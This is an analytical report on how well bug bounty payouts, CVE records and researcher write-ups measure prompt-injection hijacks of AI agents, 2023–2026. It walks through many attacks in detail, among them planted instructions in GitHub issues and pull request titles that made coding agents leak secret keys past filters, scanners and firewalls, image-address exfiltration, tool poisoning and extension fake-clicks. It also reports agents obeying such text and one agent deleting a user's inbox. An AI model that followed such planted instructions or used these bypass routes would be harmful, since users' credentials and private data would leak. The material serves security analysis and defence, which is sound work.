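In July 2025 SecurityWeek reported that a phishing message hidden in an email could appear in Gemini's summary of that email. Under Google's later bounty rules, an attack fits the phishing category only if it persists and affects other users through code on a Google-branded site. A misleading summary would therefore probably earn nothing, even though it could trick a user into giving away a password.

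Excluding known issues also removes evidence of how often different people find the same bug. A programme that accepts only the first report leaves repeats out of its total of valid findings, and Google does not publish them separately.

Google's 2025 payments show how much bounty totals depend on when a company invites people to look for bugs. Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities that year, according to heise online's *Google*. An invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April accounted for more than $400,000 of rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The dedicated AI programme, which existed for only the last three months of the year, paid another $390,000 according to heise online, or $350,000 according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. If those sums do not overlap, the event and the new programme produced more than 80% of the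 year's AI rewards.

HackerOne reports the same pattern among its customers. Programmes that had updated their scope in the previous six months received over four times as many submissions as those that had not updated it for more than 18 months. Busy programmes may be more likely to update their scope, so the updates may not account for the whole difference. Still, hundreds of programmes added AI to their scope in the same year that AI reports tripled.

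### Why rewards rise

The average reward per AI report rose 42% in HackerOne's 2025 figures, while the average bounty for all flaws rose 4%, so a general rise in bounties explains little of the AI increase. AI bugs could be getting scarcer, since researchers would want more money for a longer search. The bugs could also be more damaging, or vendors could be competing for the same researchers.

The average can also rise without any change in prices, if a larger share of reports are high-severity. In HackerOne's data, software companies typically paid $500 for a medium-severity flaw and $1,500 for a high-severity one. If 20% of reports are high-severity and the rest medium, the average is $700. If the high-severity share grows to 50%, the average rises 43% to $1,000. A shift of that size is plausible for products that gained tools and access to private data during the year, because the same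 injection then does more harm. HackerOne does not publish severity figures for AI reports, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

The average reward rose while the number of reports tripled, which looks more like growing demand from vendors than scarcity alone. When a good becomes scarce, its price usually rises but people sell less of it. Bounties are an imperfect market because vendors set the price before anyone starts searching, but the rise in both rewards and reports suggests that in 2024–25 there were plenty of AI bugs for anyone willing to pay.

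Google sets its bounties mostly by how much damage a bug could do. An account takeover through a flagship product earns more than the same attack through a lesser one, even if both take equally long to find. Payouts for Google's AI bugs were not unusually high. The Tokyo event paid about $5,700 per report, compared with about $4,900 at a general event in Las Vegas and about $12,300 at one on Google's cloud services.

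There is better evidence that vendors compete for researchers. HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%, and compared the twelve weeks before with the twelve weeks after. Valid reports fell in 73% of the programmes, and the average fall was 22%. HackerOne had no comparison group, so some of the fall could be natural decline, because a vendor is most likely to cut rewards after a costly run of reports. HackerOne also has an interest in persuading customers to pay well. But the result fits the account of its co-founder Michiel Prins, who says in the same report that internet and cryptocurrency companies raised rewards steeply to attract talent, while governments and retailers tightened theirs.

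A price is more informative when the vendor explains why it changed. In 2026 Google cut its standard rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser, in some cases to a tenth of the old amount, and raised the top reward for attacks on its Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, AI tools had made many bugs easy to find, and Google wanted to spend more on the kinds they still missed. It still expected to pay out more in total than in 2025. One would expect rewards to fall and total payouts to rise when bugs are plentiful and easy to find.

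Google has not announced a similar cut for hijacking bugs. If AI systems became as good at finding hijacks as they are at finding memory errors, the price of a simple hijack should fall first, while attacks that need several steps keep their value. Sprague expects the same split across bounties in general, with routine findings earning less. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards. The average payment could therefore rise because researchers choose to report more complex bugs, even if simple ones remained common.

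### The flood of reports

Somebody has to check each report before it counts as valid. In May 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, complained that AI-written reports were wasting the maintainers' time. In a post that Willison quoted, Stenberg wrote that the project was "effectively being DDoSed", comparing the reports to an attack that knocks a website offline with junk traffic. The project began to ban anyone who submitted what it judged to be "AI slop", and Stenberg had yet to see a valid security report made with AI help.

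By 2026 many AI-assisted reports were valid, and the new problem was their volume. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people who report flaws in open-source software, stopped taking new reports because so many were arriving. On HackerOne, the number of valid reports still waiting for a fix rose 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though the average time to fix one fell from 135 days to 62. Security leaders surveyed by HackerOne estimated that validating one critical finding takes 30 hours on average.

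When a team can't check every report it receives, the number of bugs it confirms can fall even as researchers find more. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a month. One month it receives 100, of which 40 are real, and it confirms all 40. A year later it receives 300 in a month, of which 60 are real. If it picks 100 of them at random to check, it will confirm about 20, half as many as before, even though researchers found 50% more bugs.

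HackerOne's total of valid reports was still rising in the year to June 2026, so the platform overall had not reached that point, though some companies may have. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved findings they had not verified. Bounty totals would not include any real hijack among those findings.

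Bug bounty platforms have responded by automating the checks. HackenProof handles 70% of submissions without a human and aims for 85% by the end of 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). In April 2026, HackerOne also announced a paid validation service for companies overwhelmed by AI-discovered flaws (HackerOne, 2026).

Google now wants short Chrome bug reports with concrete proof, typically a file or a few steps that reproduce the bug. This works well for a crash that happens every time, but a hijack may succeed on only one attempt in five, and the vendor may update the model before checking the report. A hurried or automated reviewer who tried each such attack once would reject about four in five valid reports. Programmes that required the same proof for hijacks would therefore undercount the less reliable attacks, and the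 undercount would grow as training made models comply less often. The resulting fall in accepted reports would partly reflect real progress, because an attack that usually fails is less dangerous, though it can still work for an attacker who sends a thousand emails.

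## Vendor advisories and CVE records

A hijacking report can pass triage and earn a bounty without leading to a CVE record. The CVE system works best for flaws like CVE-2024-3303 in GitLab, a software development platform. That flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks). GCVE's *CWE 1427* reproduces the record, which gives three ranges of affected versions, the first running from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5. Anyone who runs GitLab can check their version against those ranges to see whether they need to update.

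### Products, versions and owners

At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security described CVE as a naming system. A shared number lets vendors, scanning tools and customers refer to the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the numbers, often for flaws in their own products. A flaw fits the system easily if it belongs to one product, affects particular versions and has an obvious owner, but many hijacking bugs don't meet these conditions.

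Customers cannot check the version of a hosted assistant, so the CVE record for EchoLeak does not list one. A later model change can also weaken a fix without anyone outside the vendor noticing.

The weakness may also lie in the model's behaviour rather than in the code around it. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE programme, describe an AI working group trying to clarify when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. By a later meeting, the group had drafted a playbook that covers prompt injection, and it emphasised that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. This rule is workable, but a record will tend to describe the filter or permission that failed and leave out the model's tendency to comply.

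Deciding who is responsible for a flaw is even harder, because an agent may combine one company's model with another's tools and a third's platform, under settings that the customer chose. Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA told the forum that AI tools were finding flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects where it was unclear who should issue the CVE number. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys wanted CVE information to show how flaws combine into an attack path. Both were talking about software in general, but agent hijacks nearly always combine weaknesses, some of which would look too minor on their own to deserve a record.

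### One identifier among eight incidents

OWASP's first round-up of major AI security incidents for 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April, and OWASP (2026) warns that it is "not designed to be an exhaustive report". The news site Claw Times lists the round-up's eight incidents and gives a CVE identifier for only one, a flaw in the agent-building framework Flowise that attackers were already using to run their own code on other people's servers.

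Most of the eight incidents could never have had a CVE record, so the one-in-eight figure is less damning than it sounds. In the Mexican case, attackers used Claude to break into government agencies and expose about 150 GB of tax and voter data, but they did not hijack anyone's agent. An agent running in OpenClaw deleted a user's inbox, apparently without an attacker. Meta's internal agent leaked data, but a company has little reason to publish a CVE record for a system that only its own staff use. Two other incidents were a breach through compromised versions of the LiteLLM software and a malware campaign that exploited interest in leaked Claude Code source code.

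That leaves three flaws in products that customers use: the one in Flowise, excessive default permissions in Google's Vertex AI, and GrafanaGhost, an indirect prompt injection that could extract data through the AI features of Grafana, a monitoring tool. One in three is therefore a fairer figure for the share with identifiers, but three flaws are too few to estimate a rate. GrafanaGhost, the clearest case of indirect injection among the eight, has no identifier in the list. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* attributes many of the risks in the round-up to misconfiguration, excessive permissions and design flaws, which are hard to describe as faults in a specific software version.

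The round-ups do not form a time series either. OWASP's editors chose eight cases for the first edition of 2026 and six for the second, so the fall reflects their choices. The second edition covers the period from 1 April, which overlaps with the first by eleven days.

### Comment and Control

The best-documented gap in the CVE list involves flaws in three coding agents that read text from GitHub. Security engineer Aonan Guan found the first flaw, then worked with Johns Hopkins University researchers on the other two. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) explains the attacks, and *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) adds a timeline and reports the vendors' silence.

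GitHub Actions runs automated jobs in response to events in a project, such as an outsider opening an issue or a pull request (a proposed code change). An agent in such a job reads the outsider's text and has access to the secret keys it needs to call its model and post results. In Guan's attacks, the planted text contained instructions to run a command that revealed the keys and then publish the output on GitHub, where the attacker could collect it. The attacker needed no server of their own, so blocking connections to unknown sites would not have helped.

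Guan started with Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking pull requests for security problems. The tool inserted the pull request's title directly into Claude's prompt and didn't limit the commands Claude could run. Claude followed instructions in the title and posted the output as a "security finding". When Guan reported this in October 2025, Anthropic asked whether the method could also reach more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could extract an Anthropic key and a GitHub access token. An attacker could then change the title back to something innocent and delete the bot's comment. GitHub limits the danger by default by withholding secrets from jobs started by pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project, but some projects override this setting.

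Google's Gemini CLI Action included issue titles and comments in its prompt. Researchers added a fake section labelled as trusted, and Gemini posted its own key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent took more work, because GitHub had added three protections to the model's own resistance:

- A filter removed secrets from the commands that Copilot ran. Other programs on the same machine still had them, and the commands could inspect those programs.
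- A scanner checked Copilot's code changes for anything that looked like a GitHub key. Encoding the keys in a different alphabet disguised them.
- A firewall restricted outgoing connections. It had to allow GitHub itself, so the stolen keys left as part of an ordinary code change.

This attack also needed a person to assign the issue to Copilot. Guan hid the instructions in a type of comment that GitHub does not display, so the person would have seen only a harmless request.

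| Agent | Bounty | Vendor's response | CVE record or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | None |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | None |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | None |

The vendors judged similar attacks very differently. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub first closed the report as informative, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then sent GitHub the list of secrets that Copilot's own filter was supposed to remove, which was good evidence that GitHub had meant to prevent this. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March 2026, but still described the flaw as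 a known architectural limitation. GitHub's flaw requires a human to assign the issue, which may justify a lower rating than Anthropic's, but hardly one this much lower. If a vendor publishes only severe flaws, judgements like these determine which ones it publishes.

The repairs were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google had left Gemini's tools unchanged, and that the method would in principle still work against Anthropic's tool with different text. Guan had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, but said that another ordinary command returns the same information as the blocked one. Anthropic now advises customers to use the tool only on trusted pull requests. If the main remedy is a warning in the documentation, there is no safe version to list in a CVE record.

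Comment and Control would presumably count as three valid reports in bounty statistics, but it has no CVE record. EchoLeak, which Microsoft rated slightly less severe than Anthropic rated its flaw, got a record even though customers didn't have to do anything. Some customers affected by Comment and Control did have to act, because Guan told Lyons that they had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version and would not receive a fix automatically.

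### Who publishes what

OpenAI has the most explicit rules. In its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) says it will generally issue CVE numbers for flaws in software it distributes, but generally not for flaws on its own servers. A flaw must be exploitable and important. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other problems of model behaviour, misconfigurations, and "defense-in-depth fixes", which add another layer of protection. The policy applies only to flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes.

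Under these rules, a planted instruction that hijacks a coding tool on a user's laptop could lead to a CVE record, but the same instruction hijacking ChatGPT on OpenAI's servers generally would not. If OpenAI's own testers found either flaw first, the policy would not cover it. Vendors have also fixed many hijacks by adding checks on outgoing links, and OpenAI could reasonably class such a check as defence in depth.

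Microsoft has promised to publish CVE records for critical cloud flaws, though its EchoLeak notice gave little detail. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, published neither a CVE record nor an advisory for the Copilot Agent flaw. Google did not publish an advisory for the Gemini CLI Action flaw either, although its security team had accepted the report and credited five researchers.

Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority only on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). CISA had already said that AI companies should play a bigger part in the CVE programme, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Before the designation, flaws in Anthropic's products could get CVE numbers, but not always where customers would look.

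Two flaws have been found in Claude Code's network sandbox, which is supposed to protect users by letting the coding agent connect only to approved sites, even when an injection has manipulated the model. One flaw made the sandbox allow all connections when it was told to block them all. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that this flaw was recorded as CVE-2025-66479, but that the record names a software library called sandbox-runtime instead of Claude Code. Guan complained that most Claude Code users do not know the library exists.

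Guan reported the other flaw, which let an attacker write a web address that the sandbox treated as an approved site but the operating system treated as the attacker's. The flaw had been present since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had already found the flaw and shipped a fix on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report, so it marked the report as a duplicate. According to Guan, Anthropic issued no CVE number and did not mention the flaw in its release notes.

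### Search terms and totals

No official yearly count of hijacking records exists, and unofficial ones depend heavily on what people search for.

| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | AI frameworks and their implementations in the US National Vulnerability Database, without secondary tools | 4 in 2024, 13 in part of 2025 |
| AKAOMA | Any CVE record associated with Anthropic | 27 by 12 May 2026, the earliest from August 2025 |
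| Google | Vulnerabilities in AI-related software | Fewer than 600 in 2025, more than 1,500 in January to August 2026 |

Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) comes closest to a yearly count of injection records. All four of its 2024 cases involved prompt injection, but it is unclear whether all thirteen of its 2025 cases did, so we can't be sure whether injection cases rose or fell. Google's 2025 total is dozens of times higher because it also covers ordinary flaws in AI software.

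The figure from AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* also includes flaws of every kind. The earliest Anthropic record dates from August 2025, although Willison's list of hijacks up to February 2025 already included Anthropic's Claude app, a hosted assistant. Anyone who relied on CVE records would think that Anthropic's products had no hijacking bugs until August.

Searching by type of weakness does not solve this. The CVE list uses a separate set of categories, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), in which CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts so that the model cannot distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* suggests that a different category may be needed when the prompt includes third-party material that the product should not have trusted, and gives indirect prompt injection as an example. A search for CWE-1427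 could therefore miss the injections that matter most for agents.

Searching for "prompt injection" finds the GitLab flaw but misses EchoLeak, which Microsoft's notice calls a command injection. It is also a poor way to find sandbox flaws, because a sandbox fails in the same way whoever wrote the instructions. A search for Claude Code as the affected product would miss CVE-2025-66479, and no search would find Comment and Control.

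Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried a more flexible method. A system of AI agents sorted CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain and those about attacks on AI itself. This should catch cases that use unexpected words, but the system can only classify what a vendor has chosen to publish, which is very little for a case like EchoLeak.

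The year is ambiguous too. GitLab's flaw has a 2024 CVE number, but the record appeared in February 2025. The series starts with only four cases, so moving one of them to the next year makes a visible difference.

### The argument over silence

Vendors have good reason to keep flaws secret until they are fixed, because publishing earlier would help attackers. OpenAI, for example, asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company has a solution or sufficient mitigation.

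The vendors' reasons for staying silent afterwards are weaker. When criticised over its second sandbox repair, Anthropic said that the code change was public. But ordinary users are unlikely to read the change, and it gives a clue to anyone studying the code for weaknesses. GitHub's defence was that the flaw was a known limitation. If GitHub could not remove the limitation quickly, its customers had more reason to hear about it, since they could have kept valuable keys away from Copilot.

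Guan's main objection is that users who never hear of a flaw "may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack". Users need to do more than update. A team whose agent leaked a key has to cancel the key even after fixing the agent. A customer of a hosted assistant might likewise want to search old records for stolen data after the vendor has fixed the service. An advisory could give the affected dates, the entry point and the kind of data at risk without publishing the attack text.

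### Trends that the records can support

Vendors are much more likely to publish flaws in installed tools than in hosted assistants, so a change in the mix of products can reverse the apparent trend. For example, if vendors issued records for 60% of the hijacking flaws found in installed tools and 10% of those found in hosted assistants, a shift towards hosted assistants could reduce the number of records even while the number of flaws found rose.

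| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in installed tools | 20 | 10 |
| Flaws found in hosted assistants | 20 | 40 |
| All flaws found | 40 | 50 |
| CVE records | 14 | 10 |

In these invented figures, people find 25% more flaws in the second year, but the number of records falls by 29%. In the first year, installed tools account for half the flaws and 86% of the records. Much of the difference between coding tools and hosted assistants in the CVE list comes from the rules on publishing, but a reader could easily conclude that coding tools are far more dangerous.

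Changes in those rules are just as much of a problem. Gamblin told the CVE forum that part of the general growth in records comes from more organisations becoming CNAs. Anthropic's records may well increase now that it can issue them itself, so comparing its totals before and after July 2026 would be of little use for judging its products.

These records are most reliable for following one installed product under one set of rules. Installed tools have version numbers, so researchers can sometimes work out when a flaw entered the product and how long it survived, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD. Both Claude Code sandbox flaws date from the sandbox's general release. One lasted 37 days and the other more than five months. With a few dozen cases like these, researchers could test whether the flaws in the original sandbox were running out or whether new releases kept adding more. They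 would still need to know how hard people had looked for flaws, and the answer would apply only to the sandbox. Claude could become twice as likely to obey instructions in a stranger's pull request title without any change in the CVE records.

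## Researchers' write-ups of individual bugs, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who find a way to hijack an agent often publish a blog post or give a talk explaining how the attack got in, what the user had to do, which protections it had to get past and how data got out. These write-ups are the best public evidence on whether hijacking an agent takes more work than it used to. They are much weaker evidence of how many bugs exist, because researchers choose which bugs to write about.

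The table below compares twelve cases. Each affected a named product that people were using, and each has a working demonstration and a public account of how the attack got in and what it achieved. Where several similar bugs qualified, the table includes the best documented one. The cases were chosen to cover five surfaces, so the number of rows for each surface doesn't show how common bugs are on it.

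### Chat assistants that load images

In April 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to steal data through Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the web page its user had open. *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains the attack. Someone plants instructions on a page, for example in a comment or an advertisement. When a visitor opens the page and starts chatting with Bing Chat, it reads the planted text along with everything else. The instructions make the model summarise the page and the conversation and put the summary into the web address of an image. When the chat window tries to display the image, the visitor's browser sends a request containing the summary to the attacker's server, without the visitor clicking on anything.

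Microsoft took about two months to fix this. The part of the fix that Rehberger could see was a content security policy that let browsers load images for Bing Chat only from a few Microsoft addresses. EchoLeak's discoverers later had to bypass the same kind of policy.

Also in April 2023, Roman Samoilenko demonstrated a clumsier version of the attack on ChatGPT. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes how a website could add instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, so that the visitor pasted them into ChatGPT with the text. The attack again used an image to send out the data.

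Vendors disagreed about whether they were responsible for fixing this. Anthropic closed the image route in Claude in 2023, while OpenAI declined to act, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. OpenAI began to check image addresses that December, eight months after the first report. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger reported that the check worked only in the web version and still let some data through.

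In September 2023 Rehberger tried the same attack on Google's chatbot, Bard, which had just gained access to users' documents and email. The planted text was in a shared Google Doc. This time a content security policy blocked images from unknown servers but allowed Google's own domains, and Google lets anyone run small scripts on one of them. Rehberger wrote a script there that recorded whatever arrived in an image request. Bard put the data in the right place only when given worked examples, and Rehberger needed ten attempts to get the planted text right. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger calls this chain "a bit more complex" than the earlier ones. Google fixed the flaw within a month, apparently by filtering image addresses.

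The image attack then turned up in other kinds of product. Rehberger reported it in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, in February 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, GitHub confirmed a fix in June and seems to have stopped displaying images altogether. *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags* (Chi, 2026), a post on a vendor's blog, says the attack still works.

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could send an attacker the user's name, approximate location and messages in the conversation after the user asked it to summarise a web page. Adversa had tried the attack 20 times since June, and it had worked 40% of the time, according to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection*, a running list of news reports. Write-ups usually omit success rates.

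### Email, calendars and documents

Microsoft had closed the image route by 2024, so Rehberger needed another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* sets out the attack, which went like this:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email, or shares a document, that contains instructions.
2. The victim asks Copilot about it.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and searches the victim's other messages, for instance for login codes, without asking permission.
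4. It adds what it finds to a link, using special characters that the screen does not show.
5. The victim clicks on the link, which looks harmless, and the browser sends the hidden text to the attacker.

Rehberger's first report, in January 2024, covered only the invisible characters, and Microsoft closed it the next day as low severity. Microsoft opened a case in February, after Rehberger used the same characters to steal sales figures. By July the attack no longer worked, though planted instructions could still influence Copilot. Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links, but Microsoft did not answer when Rehberger asked for details of the fix.

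A year later, EchoLeak worked without a click, but it had to get past four protections. In September 2025, in an attack called ForcedLeak, researchers combined prompt injection with an expired web domain to steal customer records from Salesforce. In December, SecurityWeek reported on GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise that could start from an email, a calendar invitation or a document and, like EchoLeak, needed no click.

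Some newer attacks put the instructions in the address of a link to the assistant instead of in an email, and the assistant runs them when the user clicks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, needed only one click on a genuine Microsoft link and continued to steal data after the user had closed the chat. The security company Varonis found CoSnitch, a related set of flaws in the same product that could let an attacker take data from connected apps. Varonis learned of an undocumented part of the link format by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run without the user's involvement. Microsoft patched the CoSnitch flaws in August 2026, eight months after they were reported.

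Two companies independently found ways to make Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, send internal data to an outside server. PromptArmor used an uploaded file, and Varonis used a link. The Hacker News could confirm a fix for only one of them. The use of different routes suggests that Rovo had several weaknesses, since both companies would probably have found the same one if only one or two had been left.

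### Tool connectors

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced. An MCP server offers a set of tools, each with a description that the model reads to learn what the tool does and how to call it. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs pointed out that attackers could plant instructions in these descriptions, which it called tool poisoning.

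Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrates the attack on Cursor, a popular coding agent. The user installs a server that offers a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description, which the user normally does not see in full, contains instructions for the model to read files containing the user's passwords and keys and to include them in an extra field when it calls the tool. When the user asks for a sum, Cursor displays an approval box with a shortened version of the call that omits the stolen keys. The user approves, and the call sends the keys to the attacker's server.

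In a second experiment, the malicious tool's description made the agent send every email to the attacker, whatever recipient the user had named. The agent sent the emails with a different, trusted tool, and the malicious tool never had to run. A server can also provide harmless descriptions until the user approves it, then change them.

Tool poisoning was not an entirely new idea. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes a hijack Rehberger found in 2023 that crossed from one ChatGPT plugin to another. Unlike the email attacks, tool poisoning requires the user to install something from the attacker.

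That condition no longer applied in a case from July 2026. Microsoft publishes an official MCP server for Azure DevOps, its platform for managing software projects. Manifold Security found that an outsider could hijack a code reviewer's agent through this server by putting an instruction, invisible to the human reviewer, in the description of a proposed code change. Microsoft had already protected some of the server's other tools against injected instructions but had missed the one that made this attack possible.

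Research from the following month suggests that models had become harder to fool in at least some cases. ASSET Research Group tested coding agents connected to malicious servers and found that an agent could refuse a blunt request to steal data but comply when the request was split into routine-looking pieces, such as one in a tool's description and another in its output. Invariant's attack on Cursor sixteen months earlier had not needed to split up its request.

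### Coding agents

Rehberger published about one report a day in August 2025. Of the 29 posts in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, 24 concern coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, Google Jules, Amazon Q and Windsurf. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) notes that the tools were all vulnerable to classic problems. Amp, for example, leaked data through images, as Bing Chat had done in 2023, while Claude Code and Amazon Q leaked data through network lookups.

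The consequences were worse than in 2023, when a hijacked chatbot could leak what it had read. Several of these agents would run an attacker's commands on the developer's computer.

In December 2025 Ari Marzouk published more than 30 flaws in AI coding editors, found over six months, under the name IDEsaster. According to The Hacker News (2025), 24 had CVE identifiers, and the attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the editors. Marzouk was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI editor tested. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter and podcast, traces this to a base layer of software that the editors share. The total therefore probably overstates the number of separate mistakes, since a single risky feature in the base layer can produce a flaw in every product built on it.

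Kiro, Amazon's coding editor, keeps a settings file that lists its MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Its ordinary ability to edit files extended to this one. Researchers at Intezer and Kodem Security hid instructions in a web page and asked Kiro to summarise it. Kiro followed the instructions and rewrote the settings file, and the attacker's code then ran on the developer's machine. Kiro relies on a person to approve anything risky, but the developer had no chance to refuse. Amazon has patched the flaw, which has a CVE record. Rehberger had reported a different-looking route to the same outcome in Kiro a year earlier.

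Other attacks use the places where programmers discuss code. In February 2026 SecurityWeek reported that instructions in a GitHub issue could let an attacker take over a whole repository if someone opened a Copilot coding session from that issue. In July Noma Security showed that a public issue could make GitHub's new Agentic Workflows copy private code into a public comment, but only if the organisation had given the agent access to its private repositories. Another attack of this kind is Comment and Control, the attack on three coding agents for which no vendor issued a CVE record.

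### Browser agents

A browser agent can click and type on any site where its user is logged in. Perplexity launched Comet, a browser with such an agent, in July 2025, and the rival browser company Brave had reported a hijack by August. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* covers Brave's report and the launch of Claude for Chrome, an extension that gives Claude similar abilities in Google's browser.

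In early 2026 the security company Koi showed that a malicious website could hijack Claude for Chrome by sending prompts to the extension as soon as somebody visited the site. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that the extension had more than 3 million users and that Anthropic patched the flaw.

In April the security company LayerX found a bug called ClaudeBleed in the Claude for Chrome extension, which accepts commands from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. According to LayerX, the extension checked that a command came from the site but not which script there had sent it. Other browser extensions can run scripts inside claude.ai, so a rogue extension could give Claude any instruction and, through Claude, act in the user's Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub account. LayerX reported the bug on 27 April, and Anthropic issued what LayerX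 considers a partial fix on 6 May, according to CyberScoop.

The fix restricted outside callers to nine tasks that Anthropic had written. Manifold Security then examined how Claude for Chrome starts those tasks, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the results in July. The extension waits for a click on a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers label every click as coming from a person or from a script, but the extension did not check the label. A rogue extension could create the button, choose one of the nine tasks and fake a click with six lines of code. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

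By default, Claude asks for approval before it reads anything, so the user would see an unexpected request and could refuse it. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in automatic mode. Manifold demonstrated the fake click but not the theft of the resulting data.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News unpacked the version current in July and found the check still missing, although Manifold says a single line of code would add it. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) compares the problem to a fake remote control, because the extension can't reliably identify who is pressing the buttons.

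### Twelve cases compared

The last column of the first table gives the number of protections an attacker had to bypass, excluding the model's own training. The number is rough because a short write-up can leave out a step.

| Made public | Case | Surface | Entry point | What the user does | Protections bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | ChatGPT | Chat | Text copied from a website | Pastes it into the chat | 0 |
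| Jun 2023 | Bing Chat | Chat | Web page | Chats with the page open | 0 |
| Late 2023 | Google Bard | Chat | Shared document | Uses Bard with the document | 1 |
| Aug 2024 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email and documents | Email or shared document | Asks about it, then clicks a link | 1 |
| Apr 2025 | Cursor with a poisoned tool | Tool connector | Tool description | Installs the tool and approves a call | 1 |
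| Jun 2025 | EchoLeak | Email and documents | Email | Asks a question on a related topic | 4 |
| Apr 2026 | GitHub Copilot Agent | Coding | Hidden comment in an issue | Assigns the issue to Copilot | 3 |
| May 2026 | ClaudeBleed | Browser | Another extension | Has installed that extension | 1 |
| Jul 2026 | Claude for Chrome, fake click | Browser | Another extension | Has installed it, and approves the task or has turned approval off | 0 |
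| Jul 2026 | Kiro | Coding | Web page | Asks for a summary | 1 |
| Aug 2026 | Atlassian Rovo | Email and documents | Uploaded file | Uses Rovo with the file | 0 |
| Aug 2026 | Grok | Chat | Web page | Asks for a summary | 0 |

| Case | Outbound channel | Worst effect shown | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Image address | Leaked the conversation | Check on image addresses |
| Bing Chat | Image address | Leaked the page and conversation | List of permitted image sites |
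| Google Bard | Image address on a Google domain | Leaked the conversation | Apparently a filter on image addresses |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link | Leaked emails and login codes | Apparently stopped displaying links |
| Cursor with a poisoned tool | The tool call itself | Leaked security keys | None at publication |
| EchoLeak | Image address relayed by Teams | Leaked anything in Copilot's context | Removal of links and images from outside content |
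| GitHub Copilot Agent | Code change on GitHub | Leaked access keys | None announced |
| ClaudeBleed | Actions in the user's accounts | Controlled Gmail, Drive and GitHub | Limit of nine tasks |
| Claude for Chrome, fake click | None shown | Started a task that reads Gmail | None by 14 July 2026 |
| Kiro | None needed | Ran the attacker's code | Patch |
| Atlassian Rovo | Web request | Leaked internal company data | None confirmed at publication |
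| Grok | Web request | Leaked personal details and prompts | None at publication |

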